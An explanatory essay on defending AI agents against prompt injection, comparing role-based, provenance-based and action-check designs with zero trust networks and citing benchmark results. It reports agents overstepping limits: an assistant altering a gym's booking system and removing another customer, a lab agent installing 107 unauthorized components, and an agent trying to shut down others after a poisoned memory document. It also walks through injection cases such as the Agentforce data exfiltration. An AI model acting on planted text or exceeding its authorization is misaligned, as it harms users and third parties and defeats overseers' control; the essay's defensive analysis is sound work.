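Brauchler proposes changing an agent's permissions according to what enters its context, which he calls dynamic capability shifting. In one of his examples, a user asks about the weather, and the weather service returns a forecast followed by an instruction to buy a book a hundred times. If the harness removes the purchasing tool before the model reads the forecast, the model can't follow the instruction.

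David C recommends a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading the email, the invoice agent would have only the printing company's privileges. The printing company is allowed to send the firm an invoice but not to make payments from the firm's account, so the agent couldn't pay.

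Brauchler gets around this by using two models, somewhat as CaMeL does. If a user wants a raincoat, a model without access to sensitive tools reads the product reviews and returns only the product number of a coat. The model that can make purchases never sees the reviews. A false review could still determine which coat the first model picks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

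- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The invoice agent has all three. The firm could remove any one of them, with different results.

| Property removed | Possible design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads mail only from approved suppliers | The planted sentence still arrives, because the printing company is an approved supplier |
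| Sensitive access | The agent can't use the firm's files or payment system | The agent can't pay the invoice |
| Ability to act | The agent prepares the payment, and the employee approves it | The agent can finish the job, but its safety depends on her review |

An agent may switch combinations during a session. For instance, it could search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

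Meta states that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks, but neither Meta nor Brauchler's slides provide measurements. The closest test is of AgentDojo's built-in defense, although that defense doesn't react to what the agent reads. Shi and colleagues found that the defense allowed more attacks than Progent and made the agent less useful, because it can only remove a tool completely or permit every use of it.

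### When a person has to approve

All of these designs leave some actions to human approval. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking. It compares this to an attack on login systems, where an intruder with a stolen password sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no figures for agents.

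Rare attacks are hard to catch, even for an accurate reviewer. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is malicious, the employee reviewing them will see a malicious request about once every 50 working days. Progent could reduce the number of decisions, since only 6 percent of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. The zero attack success rate with human review shows what an attentive reviewer can achieve in an experiment, but an employee may not match it after months of routine requests.

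The request can also be misleading. In another of Brauchler's examples, the model asks the user to approve a friend request, but when the user agrees, the model calls a tool that transfers money. To prevent this, the harness should generate the question from the tool call instead of letting the model write it. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the invoice, the employee should see the amount, the account number and whether that number matches the supplier file.

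The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade the agent that no approval is necessary. NIST notes that users can be interrupted less often if they approve a plan for the agent's actions in advance. This works best when the agent can plan its steps before it reads any untrusted text.

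### What governments and OpenAI recommend

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 applies zero trust to agents. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, that a central decision point check every request, and that agents receive credentials for important actions only when they need them. OpenAI gives similar advice on most of these points.

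One of the agencies' examples shows why a single check is not enough. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and evaluates these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity.

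The agencies are more cautious than OpenAI about which jobs to give agents. They say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude making payments. OpenAI would let an agent pay routine invoices if its task is limited and new commitments need independent approval. The agencies' position is easier to defend while there is so little evidence about how well the controls work together, but many companies want agents for the tasks it rules out.

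NIST has not yet settled how its identity standards should apply to agents. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection. They propose to build on existing standards, including the OAuth standard for access tokens. The initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

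*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says that a summary of the comments is available and that NIST is still collecting feedback. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples, like the one it produced for zero trust networks.

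### Harm that passes the checks

An agent can do harm through actions that its policy allows. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent renews the firm's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can continue processing invoices. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but the renewal commits the firm to a contract that nobody asked for. A policy for paying one particular invoice would block the renewal. It is much harder to write a rule that separates necessary payments from unwanted ones when the task is to get the month's invoices processed.

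This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had authorized the goal but not these steps. A check in the booking system could have prevented both steps, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

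False information can also lead an agent to choose badly among permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to favor the attacker's product over other valid options. If the user asked the agent to choose and buy a product, the purchase is within its permissions. A policy could limit the price and the list of sellers, but checking whether the product was the best choice would require repeating the agent's work.

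Policies on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells its user. Suppose the email falsely says that the printing company has changed banks. The payment tool refuses the new account because it isn't on file, and the agent reports the change to the employee. If she believes the agent and updates the supplier file herself, the next payment will satisfy every rule and go to the attacker.

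## Where the comparison between networks and contexts holds and fails

The idea of checking each of an agent's tool calls comes largely from zero trust, and people often defend it by comparing a model's context with a computer network. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A system that grants authority by location trusts whatever is there implicitly, without checking who or what it is.
2. In networks, implicit trust let an intruder who had got into one machine spread to others.
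3. Language models give text authority according to its location in the context.
4. Agents therefore need a check on every request, as in a zero trust network.

The argument works only if roles share the features that made network locations unsafe.

### Proposals and critics

Several organizations have made parts of this argument. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) says that perimeter security has trouble protecting language model products, whose databases, prompts and outside services create new ways for data to leak. OpenAI cites NIST's zero trust guide and tells companies to assume that context is untrusted. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* argues most directly that companies relying on input filters are "defending the wrong perimeter", because attackers will sometimes fool the model anyway. It says that ordinary software should check each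 consequential action.

Other proposals focus on identity. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) would give every model a cryptographic identity and authenticate each call between users, models and tools. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, calls identity checks "necessary but insufficient", because a hijacked agent still has its valid identity. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that current methods verify a token or certificate but not the agent's system prompt or what it is about to do.

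The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that zero trust assumes users and programs behave predictably, which agents don't. That criticism is a little unfair, because zero trust starts by assuming an attacker is already inside the network. The newsletter also endorses a useful addition called least agency, which means limiting what an agent can decide as well as what it can access. For example, a developer might give the agent a fixed query form instead of open access to a database.

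Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. It calls for permissions limited to a single task and memory that attackers can't poison. Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* says the white paper cites no sources and gets the history of zero trust wrong, but accepts the engineering.

### A role is more like an entry point than an address

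The sender of a packet fills in its source address, but the harness assigns a text's role. A role is therefore more like the connection on which a packet reaches a router, which an outsider can't forge.

The old internal networks trusted whatever was inside them, whereas text in a context's tool role is supposed to have no authority. A closer comparison is with the firewalls Kindervag installed, which gave each connection a numbered trust level. The system prompt is like traffic from a trusted connection, and web pages are like traffic from an untrusted one.

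These differences weaken the argument but don't defeat it. The harness has a record of the true role, but Ye and colleagues found that the model also infers roles from style, which an attacker can imitate. It is as if a router recorded the right connection but the receiving machine relied on the name written in the packet.

Even a reliable entry point doesn't show who is using it. O'Reilly recounts that in September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An attacker could put instructions into a web form for potential customers, and when an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent sent customer data to an outside domain. That domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. So a check on an agent's actions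 can also trust a location after its owner has changed.

### Spread within a context and between contexts

Machines in a network are separate, so an intruder who controls one still has to break into the next. A context is more exposed in this way because it has no such barriers, and the model can draw on any earlier token when it produces a new one. The planted sentence in the invoice email doesn't have to move anywhere to influence a decision about the firm's files.

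Text can spread from one context to another only if the harness copies it, for example when it hands a job to a subagent. Lawfare uses the term "lateral movement" for malicious prompts that spread to other users, devices or systems. It also describes how a worm could infect a user's email archive and run again each time the assistant summarized old messages.

However, a text that reaches the model's context has only a chance of influencing the model, and that chance depends on the text's wording, its role and the model's training. SC Media overstates this when it writes that a model "will obey instructions from every input" in its context, because many attacks fail even without any special defense.

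### Sentences carry no credentials

A zero trust network verifies a laptop by checking that it holds a secret key, but a sentence in a model's context can't hold a key. Although a developer could attach a signature to the sentence, the model would receive the signature as more text and couldn't reliably verify it.

Software outside the model can do the verification instead. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as reimbursing an expense. An agent received a claim that someone had approved the action, along with a proof of approval, which the tool checked before acting. When the claim was false and the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super requested the action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests.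 That result follows from the tool's design, but it shows that an agent can often accept false claims of approval without causing unauthorized actions.

Showing credentials to the model can make things worse. In another of their experiments, Claude and Nemotron were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims when those claims came with an authenticated delegation of authority. The increase for true claims was similar, so the models relied more on what they read without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Showing only a verified identity had no consistent effect. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) likewise found that verifying agents' identities made a risky label more credible to the agent coordinating them. Hiding the identities was the most consistent defense. These results favor giving credentials to the software that makes the decision and keeping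 them out of the prompt.

### Genuine senders and false claims

Even a valid credential doesn't make a message true, as the invoice from the printing company's compromised billing system showed. A firm can make such deception harder by requiring several approvals. If 𝒬ₓ is the collection of groups whose joint approval is enough for an action *x*, Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest such group:

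> *κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*|, where *Q* is any group in 𝒬ₓ

If one manager can approve a payment, the cut is 1. If any two of three managers must approve it, the cut is 2, so an attacker has to corrupt or deceive two of them. The formula holds only if the managers have separate keys and honest ones don't sign unsupported claims. If all three trust the same email, the attacker may need to deceive only one source.

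A different reply is to ask what each sender is entitled to decide. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over, whether or not the text is worded as an instruction. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer, who has no authority over the amount, claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, the buyer would be the right source, and a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than prompt injection.

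Roles can't express this kind of authority because the same buyer is a proper source for one question and not for another. A zero trust policy can, since it already grants access to one resource but not the rest. But somebody has to specify which source is authoritative for each question. In these tests, the user always did this in the request, but real users often don't.

### The reader and the judge

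In a zero trust network, the policy decision point is separate from the machine that requests access. A language model lacks this separation because it reads an email and decides what to do about it in the same computation, so any text an attacker puts in the email is direct input to that decision.

The obvious answer is to move the decision out of the model. O'Reilly insists that the check be ordinary code, because a second model that judges whether an action looks dangerous would have the same weakness as the first. This is slightly too pessimistic about second models. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which measures how many participants must cooperate before an agent system can act, found that model-based review in Gemini CLI increased that number without changing what the system was authorized to do. A reviewer that hasn't read the attacker's text may also avoid the first model's mistake. But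 adding a separate reviewer is not enough, because the automatic reviewers that He and colleagues tested accepted relabeled text as the user's consent.

Ordinary code can only answer exact questions, such as whether a payment exceeds $5,000. Whether an email is phishing is not an exact question, and O'Reilly concedes that a model has to answer it. The firm can then only limit the consequences of a wrong answer, for example by making actions reversible or asking a person to approve the larger ones. The comparison with networks is therefore more useful for payments and file transfers than for summaries and advice.

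### Influence by degrees

A firewall either lets a packet through or blocks it, but text can partly influence a model even when the model has been told to disregard the source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measured this on two open-weight models that had been told only certain trusted sources could authorize an answer. Untrusted text that supported an answer still raised the answer's score 94.5 percent as much as trusted text did.

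The influence can also last. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examines how persuasive material from one task affects an agent's later tasks, where it might lead the agent to consult fewer sources and miss relevant evidence. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested agents that browse social media in the background. Misleading posts that looked credible changed the agents' answers even though the posts contained no instructions, and access to web search didn't reliably prevent this.

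Defenders of zero trust can reply that a check on the action doesn't need to measure influence, because the tool call either satisfies the policy or doesn't, however gradually the model came to its decision. That is true if the policy covers the value the attacker changed. To test what happens when it may not, Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 cases in which the attacker kept the user's task but tried to corrupt its outcome, usually by changing an amount, a recipient or a message. Some attacks stated the attacker's goal directly, and others gave false facts, rules or consequences that led to the same harm. The table shows average percentages for five models.

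| Defense | Success of all attacks | Success of attacks that state the goal | Success of attacks that misstate the current facts | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| DRIFT's filter, which removes suspected injections | 6.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Progent had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but here it hardly helped. The harmful calls used tools the task needed, and Progent's policies didn't specify the right values. In the runs the researchers examined closely, it blocked only 6 to 8 percent of such calls. CaMeL did far better because its policies required important values to come from trusted fields, but it completed few tasks. The models tested are no longer the newest, so the differences between defenses are more informative than the rates.

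In the refund case, a program that compared the agent's figure with the order record would have caught the error. Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks, which accept each important value only from a source entitled to set it. CaMeL's result suggests that no one yet knows how to apply such a rule broadly without losing most of the agent's usefulness.

### Every system has to trust something

"Never trust" can't be a complete rule for an agent, because an agent that gave no text any authority would have nothing to do. Zero trust networks also have roots of trust, such as the identity provider and Google's device inventory. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) names the roots for agents as the human user, who is the source of authority, and the software that identifies users and enforces policy, which has to work correctly. The design trusts no agent's model, because an attacker may control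 its output.

On this view, the user role can rightly carry authority if the harness reserves it for text from a person it has identified, because the role then indicates that the harness has already checked who sent the text. The role no longer indicates this if the harness also uses it for a subagent's task or a summary.

What the user has authorized can still be unclear. A network policy might allow the accounts group to open the payment application, while a user might tell an agent to "sort out this month's invoices" without specifying which actions are allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compares this kind of delegation to legal agency, in which an agent acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and notes that authority granted in ordinary language is ambiguous and depends on context.

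Leaving the model to resolve every ambiguity has its own drawback. Ye and colleagues warn that a suspicious model shifts control from people to its own judgment of what is acceptable. Checking actions outside the model avoids some of this problem, because the firm can write down the limits and change them.

### Four hard cases

A system can apply three kinds of rule to the same text. A role rule depends on the text's label, a provenance rule depends on who wrote the text and what that person may decide, and an action check depends only on the resulting tool call.

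| Case | Role rule | Provenance rule | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager forwards a supplier's request to use a new bank account | Gives the whole email no authority | Separates the manager's note from the supplier's text | Blocks the payment until someone confirms the account |
| A user asks the agent to follow a web page | Ignores the page, unless the user's request lends it authority | Follows the page on the subject the user named | Allows only the changes that the task covers |
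| A project contains an instruction file | Depends on the product | Follows the file if the project's maintainers approved it | Allows edits and tests, and blocks unapproved software |
| A payment service says to wait and retry | Treats the message as information | Believes the service about its own condition | Allows a retry if the first payment failed |

Suppose the manager forwards the supplier's message and adds "please take care of this" above it. A provenance rule can establish that the manager wrote those words, but not whether the manager is approving the new account or asking the agent to look into it. If the manager instead pastes everything into the chat, a simple rule that trusts text by its role gives the supplier's words the manager's authority too.

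*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports a case of this ambiguity at a university laboratory. The lead researcher had decided against installing a software tool, and a second agent had told the main agent to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. When the researcher said "continué", meaning "keep talking", the agent took it as approval. Within twelve minutes, it installed 107 unauthorized components, overwrote a registry and tried to run an administrator's command.

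There was no attacker, and the thread came from the researcher, so a check on the sender would have found nothing wrong. The operating system blocked the administrator's command because the agent lacked permission, which is how an action check should work, but no such check covered the earlier installations. Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning decisions like the stand-down into rules that software enforces. They can't establish how much the thread contributed, since the agent had already been inclined to install the tool and its guidelines conflicted.

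A user who asks an agent to follow a setup guide on a web page has given the page some authority, so ignoring it would be a failure. But the page may change after the user has read it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and link to it from its own memory. The document was on a website where outsiders could edit it, and later additions led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to send unauthorized emails. A provenance rule would have to record which version the user approved as well as the address. An action check could block the shutdowns without examining the document, but it would miss a harmful change to a setting the task allowed the agent to edit.

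Coding agents differ in how much authority they give a project's instruction file, so a rule based on role can treat the same words differently from one agent to another. The file's history may show whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote them, but even a maintainer's file shouldn't authorize everything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and text in the project tells it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The project's own rules should block both actions, and the agent should be able to propose a fix but not add it to the finished product. Even with these limits, the agent might waste time or propose a harmful change. The agent hardly needs to know who wrote an instruction to indent with spaces.

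Suppose the payment service replies that it is busy and that the agent should try again in 30 seconds. The agent should normally follow this tool's instruction, because the service is the right source on its own availability. It should not place the same trust in that sentence if it appears in a supplier's email. Before the agent retries, the payment system should check whether the first attempt went through, since a payment can succeed even when the request times out. A unique reference number for each invoice would let the system recognize the second request as a duplicate. If the message also told the agent to use a different account, the payment system should reject the change, because the service has no authority over where the firm sends its money.
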